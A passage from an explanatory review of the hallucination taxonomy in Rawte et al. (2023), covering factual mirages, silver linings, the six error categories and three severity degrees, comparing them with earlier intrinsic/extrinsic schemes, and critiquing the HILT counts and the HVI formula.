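# The classification of language-model hallucinations in "The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination" (Rawte et al., 2023)

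## What does the paper propose, and how does it classify a hallucinated sentence?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of existing writing. Given a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or a topic, it writes a continuation by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A likely continuation can be false. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for output that reads as a statement of fact but is false or unsupported. In one case from 2023, the prompt was a true news item about rescue workers after an earthquake in Turkey. The model's reply quoted a rescuer named Hasan Cetin on the joy of seeing people come back to life, but the researchers who checked the passage found no evidence that he exists.

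Researchers disagree about what counts as hallucination. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang et al. (2025) use the word for plausible-looking output that departs from what the user asked, from the model's own earlier text, or from established fact. These standards can conflict. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a prompt that contains a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true.

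Many papers never settle what counts as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers on text from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 that had "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% of them defined it as a confident or plausible error. Any classification of hallucinations therefore depends on a choice about what to count.

*The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Rawte et al., 2023) compares model output with facts about the world. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the claim is false or if nobody can find evidence for it. The paper's eight authors include Vipula Rawte, Amit Sheth and Amitava Das. It appeared in December 2023 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, in Singapore.

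Rawte and colleagues thought earlier work had too few categories and tied them too closely to single tasks. Researchers usually divided hallucinations into two classes, intrinsic (the text contradicts its source) and extrinsic (the text adds things the source cannot confirm). Others had studied hallucination within summarization or translation, or had picked out one narrow type, such as giving a person a nationality based on their name. Rawte and colleagues wanted categories that would fit any text a model writes from a prompt. They also used the classification to build a labelled dataset (HILT) and a score for ranking models (HVI), and tried two ways of reducing hallucination.

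The classification has three dimensions. Orientation depends on the prompt and on how far the reply strays. Category is the kind of detail that is wrong, and degree is how serious the error is.

### Orientation: true prompts and false ones

A factual mirage is a hallucination that follows a factually correct prompt, and a silver lining is one that follows a factually incorrect prompt. The second name is rather misleading, because these hallucinations have no benefit. Rawte and colleagues wanted to show that a model can hallucinate in both situations, which matters because a user who supplies only true information might otherwise expect accurate output.

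Each orientation is divided into intrinsic and extrinsic types, though Rawte and colleagues do not use these words in their older sense. For factual mirages, the types differ roughly in the size of the distortion. Given a prompt about the capital of France, a model correctly named Paris but added that Paris is the world fashion capital. Because no such official title exists, they call this correct answer with a small distortion an intrinsic factual mirage. In their extrinsic example, a model given a prompt about the engineering of the Eiffel Tower wrote that the tower opened in 1889 to mark the centenary of the "European Civil War". The opening actually marked the centenary of the French Revolution, and they treat the substitution as a serious departure from fact.

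For a silver lining, the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic has more to do with storytelling. One prompt contained a false claim about cell phone numbers becoming public. The reply had no convincing story around the claim, so it is intrinsic. Another prompt was based on the false premise that Kamala Harris and Elon Musk had married. The reply described the wedding in persuasive detail, so it is an extrinsic silver lining.

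So "extrinsic" means a large factual error in one orientation and a persuasive invention in the other. The two often occur together, but a reply to a false prompt could be badly wrong and unconvincing. It is not obvious how to classify such a reply.

The paper's appendix illustrates the contrast with pairs of examples. In one pair, the intrinsic factual mirage is a reply to a true prompt about protests in Mexico. The reply mentioned the National Electoral Institute, or INE, and the paper's correction is that INE stands for Instituto Nacional Electoral. That is the same name in Spanish, so it is hard to see what the model got wrong. In the extrinsic example, the model answered a prompt about Vladimir Putin's standing in Russia by describing a secret group of hand-picked operatives called the "Homeland Komitet Gosudarstvennoy Bezopasnosti Front". Rawte and colleagues found no evidence that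 the group exists.

In the silver lining examples, the model often rejects the prompt's false claim but then makes a different error. Given the claim that the United States has more working oil rigs than the rest of the world combined, the model answered that this was untrue, then supplied rig counts that Rawte and colleagues marked as wrong. Given the claim that Turkey is an Arab country, it correctly explained why Turkey is not one, then described Pakistan as an Arab country. Both replies count as intrinsic silver linings. The same label also covers replies that accept the false claim, so it doesn't show whether the model corrected the user.

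Some prompts are also hard to classify as factually correct or incorrect. "Engineering effort to build Eiffel tower" is a topic, which is neither true nor false. It is factually correct only in the loose sense that the tower exists and somebody engineered it. For the dataset, Rawte and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their correct prompts from *New York Times* tweets and their incorrect ones from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, so each prompt's source determined its orientation in advance.

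### Category: what kind of detail is wrong

The six categories are the most recognisable part of the scheme, largely because of their names. A golem, for instance, which in Jewish folklore is a clay figure brought to life, stands for a person the model has made up. "Time wrap" is the paper's own spelling.

| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acronym ambiguity | The expansion of an acronym | A faulty expansion of RLHF, which stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback |
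| Numeric nuisance | A number, such as an age, a date or a sum of money | A wrong figure for layoffs at Twitter |
| Generated golem | A person, invented in connection with a real event | Hasan Cetin, the earthquake rescuer |
| Virtual voice | A quotation with no evidence that anyone said it | Words attributed to the chief executive of Pfizer |
| Geographic erratum | A place | The Pentagon located in India |
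| Time wrap | The period, with events from different times run together | Barack Obama as US president during the Ukraine war |

The categories describe the hallucinated text rather than its cause. Two sentences can both contain a numeric nuisance even if the right figure was absent from one model's training data and appeared many times in the other's. A person can apply the categories by reading the text and checking the facts, with no access to the model. That is a sensible aim for a labelling scheme, and most of the table is easy to grasp at once.

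Some of the categories are hard to tell apart, most clearly when the error involves a date. One reply said that Ward Stone, a wildlife pathologist in New York State, died in 2019 at the age of 94, but he died in 2023 at 84. Rawte and colleagues classify this error as numeric nuisance. Another reply placed Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2014, although she announced it in April 2015, and they classify that error as time wrap. Both replies contain a wrong year, so an annotator would need to be told how they differ. One possible distinction is that the Clinton error puts a statement into the wrong political season, while the Stone error only gets a figure wrong.

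People and quotations overlap too. Hasan Cetin is the standard example of a generated golem, but the reply also put words in his mouth, and an invented quotation is what virtual voice is for. The order of events might decide it: if the speaker is fictitious, the quotation follows from that. Yet the virtual voice examples include an injured electrician, Tim Lang, with the comment that there is no evidence he ever existed. By that reasoning he should have been a golem. (He also appears by name in the prompt, which was supposed to be factually correct.)

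The golem category covers more than its name suggests. One reply classified as a golem described Jorge Elorza as mayor of Providence, Rhode Island, and the paper corrects this to Brett Smiley. Elorza is a real person who held the office before Smiley, so the mistake, if it is one, is about when he was mayor. Rawte and colleagues also suggest that the category can include name-and-nationality errors, which others had described separately. Their example is a person called Jung Lee who is wrongly given French nationality, and their reason is that no such person exists. That reason would not apply to a real person whose nationality the model got wrong.

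A seventh label, "miscellaneous", covers errors that fit none of the six categories. It appears only in the appendix, in the instructions for annotators, so a reader of the main text would think the list of six was complete. Including a leftover category is ordinary good practice in labelling work. Rawte and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the six do not cover everything, and they expect new categories to emerge as models develop.

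### Degree: how bad is it?

The paper also rates the degree of every hallucinated sentence as mild, moderate or alarming. It defines these degrees twice, and the two definitions measure different things.

Section 2.3 bases the degree of a hallucination on its impact and its distance from the topic. A mild hallucination has a superficial effect, a moderate one introduces facts that are fictitious or only loosely related to the subject, and an alarming one bears little resemblance to the prompt's topic. The annotation instructions in Appendix B.2 instead base degree on the amount of delusional information in the sentence. A sentence is mild if its delusional content is minimal, moderate if it is partly delusional, and alarming if it is completely delusional.

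The two measures will often agree, but Putin's imaginary secret service is a case where they can differ. A sentence describing the group's operatives and their missions is entirely invented, so it is alarming by its share of false content. It is also about Putin and his hold on power, the subject of the prompt, so by distance from the topic it would be moderate, a fictitious addition to a relevant account.

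The reverse can happen with a single wrong word. After a prompt about the shelling of a bus station in Kherson, a model wrote that President Barack Obama had announced new sanctions on Russia. Most of that sentence could stand if the name were changed, which suggests a low degree by share. But its impact may be high, because a reader who believed it would be wrong about who was governing the United States. Neither definition accounts for who might act on the error, although a wrong digit in a medical dose could do great harm despite being a tiny part of a sentence.

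Degree also overlaps with orientation. If an extrinsic factual mirage is already a serious departure from fact, an annotator who chooses "extrinsic" has partly judged severity before assigning a degree. A mild extrinsic hallucination is possible in theory, but an example is hard to imagine.

### Labelling the Eiffel Tower sentence

Two orientations, two halves, six categories and three degrees give 72 possible descriptions of a hallucinated sentence, or 84 with "miscellaneous". Annotators were instructed to split each passage into sentences, mark each sentence as containing no hallucination, an intrinsic one or an extrinsic one, and then choose the category and finally the degree. On the annotation form, "orientation" means the choice between intrinsic and extrinsic, but in the main text it refers primarily to factual mirage and silver lining. Annotators did not have to choose between those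 two because the prompt already determined which applied.

A longer version of the Eiffel Tower example contains four claims: that Gustave Eiffel designed the tower, that it opened in 1889, that the opening marked the centenary of the "European Civil War", and that construction had begun a decade earlier. Rawte and colleagues correct the last two. The centenary was that of the French Revolution, and construction began in 1887, not 1879.

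An annotator would see the prompt at the top of the screen, the full reply below it, and this sentence highlighted in red in a list at the side. The prompt counts as correct, so any hallucination is a factual mirage. The paper gives the civil war error as its example of the extrinsic kind, so the annotator would enter 2, the code for that kind.

Rawte and colleagues say that the sentence contains both a time wrap and a numeric nuisance, presumably the misplaced war and the misdated construction. But they allowed only one category per sentence, "for the sake of simplicity", and the web form enforced this with radio buttons. The annotator must therefore enter either 1 for time wrap or 5 for numeric nuisance, and the written steps give no rule for choosing between them.

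Two of the sentence's four claims are false, so its degree, judged by the share of delusional content, is moderate (code 1). The main-text definition probably gives the same degree, because the European Civil War is fictitious but the sentence stays on the subject of the tower. The full record is therefore 2-1-1 or 2-5-1, depending on which mistake the annotator noticed.

Rawte and colleagues list the one-category rule as a limitation and say they would like to explore multiple labels. The rule makes labeling quicker and loses no information when a short sentence contains one mistake. But models tend to put several claims in a sentence, so category counts made under this rule will miss some errors when a sentence contains several. A model that writes long sentences could therefore look better than one that spreads the same mistakes over several short ones.

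The three labels may also describe different mistakes in the same sentence. Taken alone, a construction date that is off by eight years looks like a small distortion, so it would be intrinsic and mild. If the annotator picks "extrinsic" because of the imaginary war and "numeric nuisance" because of the date, the record will show a serious numerical error that the sentence doesn't contain.

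## How do its categories compare with the earlier intrinsic and extrinsic distinction?

Rawte and colleagues borrowed the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" from research on summarization, in which a program writes a shorter version of a document. Researchers in that field always have the original document, so they naturally check a summary by comparing it with the original. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) based their definitions on this comparison in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They define a hallucination as any part of a summary that the document does not support. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic one adds material from outside it.

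One of their examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A summarization system wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan and the mayoralty both appear in the article, but Khan is a rival candidate for mayor, not a former mayor, so the error is intrinsic. Another system called the winner "Nigel Goldsmith", and since no Nigel appears in the article, that error is extrinsic. "2016", the year of the election, is also extrinsic because the article never mentions it, but it is correct, and the BBC journalist used it too.

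A hallucination in this sense can be true, because the definitions depend on where a claim came from. Maynez and colleagues treated its truth as a separate question.

### How often summaries hallucinate, and how often they are wrong

Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from different systems and one by the journalist. Three annotators compared every summary with its article and marked the unsupported words. A summary counted as containing a hallucination if all three had marked at least one word in common, and 73% to 79% of each system's summaries did. Extrinsic hallucinations were far more common (63% to 72% of summaries) than intrinsic ones (17% to 20%).

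The BBC journalists did no better, with hallucinations in 76.9% of their summaries. Almost all of these were extrinsic, because the "summary" was the article's opening sentence, which often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. The figure makes sense only as a measure of how much information came from outside the text, not as an error rate.

The annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to check how much of the material added by the models was true. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. However, they used a strict rule that counted a summary as factual only if all three annotators found support for everything in it.

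*Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) reported a very different figure for the same collection of BBC articles. The researchers examined 800 summaries by a newer system, BART, and labelled each of the 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items. Of the items that the source article did not support, 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm. Another 55 were intrinsic errors. In one summary, BART expanded the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct and helps the reader.

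About half of BART's extrinsic additions were true, compared with under a tenth in the earlier study. Some of that difference may come from a better system, but the two figures also measure different things, because a correct job title can pass Cao and colleagues' test even if the rest of the sentence is wrong. Both studies support keeping "unsupported by the source" separate from "false".

### Moving the distinction to other tasks

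*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee et al., 2022) extended the intrinsic and extrinsic distinction to other kinds of machine-generated text. It also defined the terms more precisely. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output is output the source can neither support nor contradict.

The source depends on the task. For a program that writes match reports, it is a table of results. If the table lists the Houston Rockets with 18 wins and 5 losses and the report gives 18 and 4, the error is intrinsic. A statement that Houston has won two games in a row is extrinsic, since the table doesn't cover it. For translation, the source is the original sentence. Translating a Chinese sentence that means "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday" as "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" is an intrinsic error, while adding that a friend went with Michael is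 an extrinsic one.

Rawte and colleagues justify their general-purpose categories by arguing, correctly, that hallucination can occur in any text-generation task. But a survey by Ji and colleagues, which Rawte and colleagues do not cite, had already applied the intrinsic and extrinsic distinction to several tasks, and it worked wherever there was a source to compare the output with.

The better argument for a new scheme is that the older distinction works poorly when a prompt contains hardly any information. If a model given the prompt "Capital of France" replied that Paris lies on the Seine, the older test would call this an extrinsic hallucination because the prompt doesn't support it. The same would apply to nearly every other true statement about Paris. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) cites evidence that intrinsic hallucinations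 are rare in models such as ChatGPT, and concentrates on extrinsic ones for that reason. If intrinsic hallucinations are that rare, dividing hallucinations into these two classes isn't much use.

False prompts cause a different problem for the intrinsic and extrinsic distinction. In the earlier example, the model correctly rejected a false claim about American oil rigs. If the prompt is the source, that correct answer contradicts it and counts as an intrinsic hallucination. Studying how models handle false claims therefore requires a test that checks replies against the facts.

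### The same words with a different test

Rawte and colleagues switch to a test based on truth but keep the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". They cite Maynez and colleagues for a definition of hallucination as content that deviates from "the real facts", but Maynez and colleagues measured deviation from a source document and counted added information as hallucination even when it was true.

The table applies the older test to the four examples that Rawte and colleagues use to define their orientations. The third column treats the prompt as the source. The last column is included because, as Ji and colleagues point out, research on question answering had no standard definition of hallucination and mostly used world knowledge as the source.

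| Prompt and reply | Label in Rawte and colleagues | Older test, source is the prompt | Older test, source is world knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France: Paris is also the world fashion capital | Intrinsic factual mirage | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Building the Eiffel Tower: it marked the centenary of the "European Civil War" | Extrinsic factual mirage | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Cell phone numbers go public: a Right to Information policy is the reason | Intrinsic silver lining | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
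| Kamala Harris and Elon Musk are marrying: the wedding took place in California | Extrinsic silver lining | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |

None of the four replies contradicts its prompt. Each adds something that the prompt doesn't mention, so all four appear to be extrinsic in the older sense, including the two that Rawte and colleagues call intrinsic. If world knowledge is the source instead, three of the four labels are the reverse of the paper's. The replies about the civil war and the wedding contradict known facts, so they become intrinsic. The reply about the fashion capital stays extrinsic, because that is a matter of opinion that no reference work can settle.

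The fashion capital example is an especially awkward case. Rawte and colleagues describe it as a correct answer with supplementary facts, and say that Cao and colleagues described the same thing. But Cao and colleagues described additions like the Juncker one, which are extrinsic in the older sense, and they had removed the intrinsic cases from their experiments.

Rawte and colleagues give old terms new meanings but don't use them consistently, which is a bigger problem than the redefinition itself. In the list of frequently asked questions at the end of the paper, they say extrinsic hallucination would be riskier because there is no way to verify it from the source prompt, which is how the older definition describes it. Ji and colleagues give much the same reason for treating extrinsic output with caution. It makes sense in their scheme because a reader can catch an intrinsic error by looking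 at the source.

The argument that extrinsic hallucinations are riskier because they can't be verified from the prompt doesn't work for the 2023 categories. Some of the "intrinsic" examples can't be verified that way either. The prompt "Capital of France" can't confirm a claim about the fashion capital, and a sentence about phone numbers can't confirm one about the Right to Information policy. If being unverifiable from the prompt makes a hallucination risky, these examples are as risky as the extrinsic ones. This matters because Rawte and colleagues leave intrinsic cases out of their score for ranking models on the grounds that they are relatively minor.

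### What the scheme adds

The intrinsic and extrinsic distinction does not record whether the prompt is true. Recording this is probably the most useful feature of the new scheme, though Rawte and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had compared true and false prompts. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) gave models true and false opening sentences and evaluated the continuations. Their main measure was the share of named items in the continuation (people, places, dates and so on) that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article.

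For the largest model, with 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), this share was 33.3% after true prompts and 40.5% after false ones. For the smallest, with 126 million, it was 63.7% and 67.7%. False prompts led to more errors at every size, and the gap was about 4 percentage points for the smallest model and about 7 for the largest. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at imitating the prompt, including its falsehoods. When they gave the largest model the claim that drinking too much alcohol can prevent cancer, and had it choose the most likely word at each step, it went on to recommend too much red meat, too much sugar and too much fat.

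The measure is crude, because a true name counts as an error if the Wikipedia article omits it. But in a check on 200 continuations, it matched an expert's judgments fairly well (a correlation of −0.77, where −1 would be perfect, since more errors should mean less factual text). These models predate chat assistants and only continued the text they were given, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about models in 2026. The gap does show that the truth of a prompt can affect the error rate, so it is worth recording whether a prompt is true.

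Lee and colleagues could compare true and false prompts because they used the same measure for both. Rawte and colleagues define "extrinsic" differently for each, which makes the comparison harder because a difference in extrinsic counts could come from the models or from the definitions.

"The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination" also classifies hallucinations by the kind of detail that is wrong and by severity. Ji and colleagues' examples include a wrong number of losses for the Rockets and the name Jerry in place of Michael, and both are classed only as intrinsic. The six categories are meant to record whether a model mostly gets numbers wrong or mostly invents people, which would help someone decide what to check in its output. Neither Maynez and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues grade hallucinations by seriousness within their two classes, so a misspelled name and an invented war can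 be classed alike. The three degrees of severity address that omission, whatever their faults.

### What it loses

The scheme has no label for a reply that contradicts what the user supplied. This is a serious gap for summarization and translation, two of the tasks Rawte and colleagues hoped to cover.

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a summary of a short text about playing basketball with a friend called Hill, and the model's summary calls the friend Lucas. Anybody who compares the two texts can see the mistake, but an annotator who checks claims against the world can't, because there is no public fact about who the user plays basketball with. The summary names the wrong friend, which would be just as wrong if Lucas existed, so "generated golem" seems a poor fit even though Lucas is an invented person.

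Ji and colleagues mention summaries of patient information forms, where a hallucination could endanger the patient. If a model changes a dose, a reader can find the error only by checking the form. Under the 2023 scheme, an annotator could call the error a numeric nuisance after a true prompt, but that label would not record that the model had been given the correct dose. This matters because a model that misreads a form needs a different fix from one that lacks a fact.

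### Two other ways to redraw the lines

Other researchers besides Rawte and colleagues also found the intrinsic and extrinsic distinction too narrow for general-purpose models. Two surveys with similar titles offer alternatives, and both still consider whether a model's output is consistent with the user's input.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, separate factuality from faithfulness. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instruction or the supplied context, or contain a logical contradiction. Zhang and colleagues use three classes, one for each standard in their definition of hallucination: input-conflicting, context-conflicting (with the model's own earlier text) and fact-conflicting. They count all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting,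 mainly to have a clear standard, but admit that this is debatable. By that standard, a new research idea would be a hallucination, although people wouldn't want to call it an error.

The Harris and Musk wedding shows how the lines differ. The reply does what the prompt invites, describing the marriage in detail, and it is false. Huang and colleagues would call it a factuality hallucination, and Zhang and colleagues would call it fact-conflicting. Neither label reveals that the user introduced the marriage. "Silver lining" does, which is a real advantage for anyone studying how models respond to misinformation. (The reply also puts the guest list at 50 and claims that everyone from the White House except Joe Biden attended. A literal-minded annotator could add a self-contradiction under either of the two surveys' schemes, but not under the 2023 one.)

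By contrast, the other two classifications have better labels for the basketball summary. Zhang and colleagues would call it input-conflicting and Huang and colleagues would call it a context inconsistency, and both labels identify the mistake exactly. Huang and colleagues also have a better category for the sentence calling Paris the fashion capital. They use "overclaim" for statements that lack universal validity because they rest on a subjective view, and give the example of a claim that the Eiffel Tower started the global green architecture movement. "Overclaim" explains what is wrong with the Paris sentence, which "intrinsic factual mirage" does not.

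### "Extrinsic" changes meaning again

"Extrinsic" has since acquired another meaning. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the input can neither support nor refute. Three of them had worked on the 2022 survey. They criticize the schemes of Huang and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues for confusing hallucination with factual error. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer has been false since the 2024 Paris games, but it is consistent with the training data, so Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination.

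This distinction is sensible if the aim is to find out why a model went wrong. But outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, so Bang and colleagues ask models about Wikipedia articles, which they assume most advanced models have seen, and about things that do not exist, which no training data could support.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) adopts nearly the same definition, but its abstract defines extrinsic hallucinations more loosely, as inconsistent with "training data or reality". The Tokyo answer is consistent with one but not the other, so this wording brings back the ambiguity that Bang and colleagues wanted to remove. Cossio does note that overlapping taxonomies make hallucination rates hard to compare between studies.

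Researchers still define the distinction differently. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the source-based definition, while *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows Bang and colleagues, who don't count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Many web pages call Paris the fashion capital of the world, so the 2023 scheme's first example of a hallucination would probably not count as one under their definition.

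## What did the authors measure with the scheme, and do the numbers hold up?

Rawte and colleagues used their scheme to label 75,000 passages of model output, 5,000 from each of 15 models, and named the dataset HILT. The models ranged from XLNet, with 340 million parameters, to GPT-4, and included GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and freely available models such as LLaMA, BLOOM and T5. Newer models have long since replaced all of them, so their scores matter less now than whether the labels and arithmetic are reliable.

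Half of each model's passages were replies to *New York Times* tweets, which counted as true prompts, and half to PolitiFact items, which counted as false ones. Neither source is uniformly true or false. One of the "factually correct" tweets is about a columnist's low opinion of Pete Buttigieg's performance in Ohio, which isn't a fact. PolitiFact rates some claims true or half true, and Rawte and colleagues do not say which ratings they drew on. One of their false prompts is a claim that people were earning less, after inflation, than when John Kitzhaber first became governor of Oregon. In their correction, they say only that the dollar amounts in the reply can't be confirmed, so it's unclear whether the prompt was false.

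### Who labelled the sentences, and how far they agreed

The team first labelled 2,000 samples in-house to write the guidelines and design the form. They then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept only those who scored over 90% against the in-house labels in a trial. Four workers labelled each sentence. The team combined their answers using MACE, a program that estimates how reliable each worker is.

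The agreement scores come from three graduate students who labeled 10% of the data, not from these workers. Both statistics correct for chance, so 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Label | Tweets: kappa | Tweets: alpha | PolitiFact: kappa | PolitiFact: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation (intrinsic or extrinsic) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Category | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
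| Degree | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The students agreed well on category, which is a bit surprising given how much the categories overlap as defined. Perhaps they had developed unwritten rules for the awkward cases. Agreement was lowest on degree, with an alpha of 0.55. Rawte and colleagues describe the agreement as "substantial to almost perfect" for all three labels, but "substantial" starts at about 0.61 on the usual scale for kappa. They attribute the lower agreement on degree to people judging the percentage of hallucination in a sentence differently. The paper's two definitions of degree probably contributed too.

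It is also odd that the kappa and alpha scores for orientation on the PolitiFact data differ by 0.08. When the labels have no order and every annotator labels every item, the two scores should be almost identical in a sample this large. Missing labels could explain the gap, but Rawte and colleagues do not mention any.

Even if the scores are accurate, they show only that three people trained on the same guidelines tended to choose the same labels, which could still be wrong. We don't know how well the crowd workers agreed with one another after passing a test based on the in-house labels.

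### Doubtful labels in the appendix

Several of the 24 labelled examples in the paper's appendix are unclear, though Rawte and colleagues presumably chose them for clarity. The plainest mistake is the correction of "National Electoral Institute" to the institute's own Spanish name.

The labels on the two factual mirage examples for time wrap appear to be swapped. In one reply, Barack Obama is president during Russia's war in Ukraine and announces sanctions. The other says the Canadian news anchor Lisa LaFlamme stopped dyeing her hair in 2018, a date the annotators could find no evidence for. Rawte and colleagues define serious departures from fact as extrinsic and small distortions as intrinsic, but they label the Obama error intrinsic and the hair date extrinsic.

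The silver linings have a different problem. Of the six intrinsic examples, five reject the prompt's false claim outright before getting some detail wrong. Besides the replies on oil rigs and Turkey, there are two that deny false claims about Hillary Clinton's policies and one that denies that no Republican accepts climate change. Of the six extrinsic examples, only one disputes the claim at all: a reply on the Amber Alert program, which said that the program was "not shut down completely" during a government shutdown. (The correction is that it never shut down.)

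In these examples, "intrinsic" mostly labels replies that correct the user and "extrinsic" replies that go along with the user's error, which is not how the paper defines the terms. If the pattern holds across the dataset, many intrinsic silver linings come from replies that got the main point right, and a researcher who used the label to count how often models repeat misinformation would get a badly wrong count.

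### The counts, and a column that doesn't add up

The October 2023 preprint gives the number of hallucinated sentences in each category. The totals below are recalculated from its individual entries.

| Category | True prompt, intrinsic | True prompt, extrinsic | False prompt, intrinsic | False prompt, extrinsic | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual voice | 14,100 | 13,950 | 5,782 | 8,712 | 42,544 |
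| Generated golem | 5,550 | 9,300 | 2,302 | 1,819 | 18,971 |
| Geographic erratum | 6,225 | 6,825 | 1,232 | 4,530 | 18,812 |
| Numeric nuisance | 2,025 | 5,250 | 3,210 | 5,760 | 16,245 |
| Time wrap | 1,650 | 4,950 | 2,228 | 3,342 | 12,170 |
| Acronym ambiguity | 675 | 550 | 1,830 | 1,255 | 4,310 |
| Total | 30,225 | 40,825 | 16,584 | 25,418 | 113,052 |

Three of the four column totals in the preprint match the sums of their entries. The fourth, for intrinsic silver linings, is 33,168, exactly twice the sum of its entries. The headline total of 129,000 annotated sentences includes this doubled figure and should be about 113,000.

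The slip reverses a comparison. In the printed totals, intrinsic silver linings outnumber extrinsic ones by 33,168 to 25,418, but the correct sum puts the extrinsic ones well ahead. If only the total is wrong, which seems more likely than six separate errors of the same kind, models that hallucinated after a false prompt more often produced the type that Rawte and colleagues consider worse.

The correction also widens the gap between true and false prompts. HILT contains 71,050 hallucinated sentences written after true prompts and 42,002 after false ones. Rawte and colleagues do not say how many sentences the models wrote after each kind of prompt, so these counts cannot be converted to rates. The higher count after true prompts therefore does not necessarily contradict the finding of Lee and colleagues that false prompts lead to more errors. In *FACTOID*, Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues (2025)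 put the whole dataset at 492,000 sentences, which would give a rough overall hallucination rate of about 23%.

Virtual voice is by far the largest category, with 38% of the total, probably in large part because of the prompts. Replies to tweets about news stories are likely to read like news reports, which are full of quotations, and PolitiFact items are often about what politicians said or want. Prompts about chemistry or cookery would surely have produced fewer invented quotations, so the 38% is weak evidence of how models hallucinate in general. The category also includes any quotation for which an annotator found no evidence, so it may include real remarks that are hard to trace.

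The preprint gives no count of the hallucinations labeled "miscellaneous", meaning those outside the six categories. That count would best show whether six categories were enough. The preprint also doesn't give the number of mild, moderate and alarming sentences. Its description of the Mechanical Turk work mentions labels for orientation and category but not for severity, so it is unclear whether the crowd workers rated severity.

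### A score that falls as the worst errors rise

The Hallucination Vulnerability Index, or HVI, is meant to turn these labels into a single number per model, from 0 to 100, with higher scores for models more prone to hallucinate. Rawte and colleagues hoped that policymakers would use it. With lighter notation, their formula is:

$$HVI = \frac{100}{2U}\Big[(N - N_{EFM})(1 - P_{EFM} + \delta_1) + (N - N_{ESL})(1 - P_{ESL} + \delta_2)\Big]$$

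U is the number of sentences the model wrote, and N is the number that contain a hallucination. N with the subscript EFM counts the extrinsic factual mirages, and with ESL, the extrinsic silver linings. The two deltas are correction terms for comparing models. Dividing by 2U averages the two halves of the bracket and gives a value per sentence, which multiplying by 100 converts to a percentage.

The paper never defines P. It is most naturally read as a proportion, so P for extrinsic factual mirages would be their share of all the model's sentences. The printed equation also has a summation sign over every sentence. The version above omits it because N is already a total, and adding it again for each sentence would give scores in the thousands.

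Suppose a model writes 100 sentences, 50 of them hallucinated, and the deltas are zero, as in Rawte and colleagues' first pass. If none of the 50 is extrinsic, each half of the bracket is 50 × 1, and the HVI is 50, the percentage of hallucinated sentences. If 10 are extrinsic factual mirages and 10 are extrinsic silver linings, each half is (50 − 10) × (1 − 0.10) = 36, and the HVI is 36. If there are 25 of each, so that every hallucination is extrinsic, each half is (50 − 25) × (1 − 0.25), and the HVI drops to 18.75.

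The model with the most extrinsic errors gets the best score, even though all three hallucinate equally often. Rawte and colleagues meant to leave out the intrinsic errors, which they considered minor, but subtracting the extrinsic count removes the serious errors instead. Reading P as the share of hallucinated sentences rather than of all sentences doesn't fix this; the last two scores become 32 and 12.5.

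The equation may be a misprint, with the published scores calculated in some other way. Readers can't check, because the paper doesn't give the number of sentences and extrinsic errors for each model.

The correction terms, or deltas, also have problems. Each delta is the average HVI of all 15 models, plus or minus the model's rank times the standard deviation (which measures how spread out the scores are). Rawte and colleagues give no rule for choosing plus or minus. They call the deltas multiplicative, but the formula adds them to a number that is at most 1. If the average is on the 0 to 100 scale, say 40, the delta is much larger than the term it is supposed to adjust, and a model's final score depends heavily on its rank in the first pass. The score also depends on which other models were compared, because adding a sixteenth would change the average, the spread and probably the ranks.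 This conflicts with the authors' hope for a uniform score for "all the present and future LLMs". They also describe HVI as "auto-computable", though people assigned its input labels by hand.

### Claims that the score table contradicts

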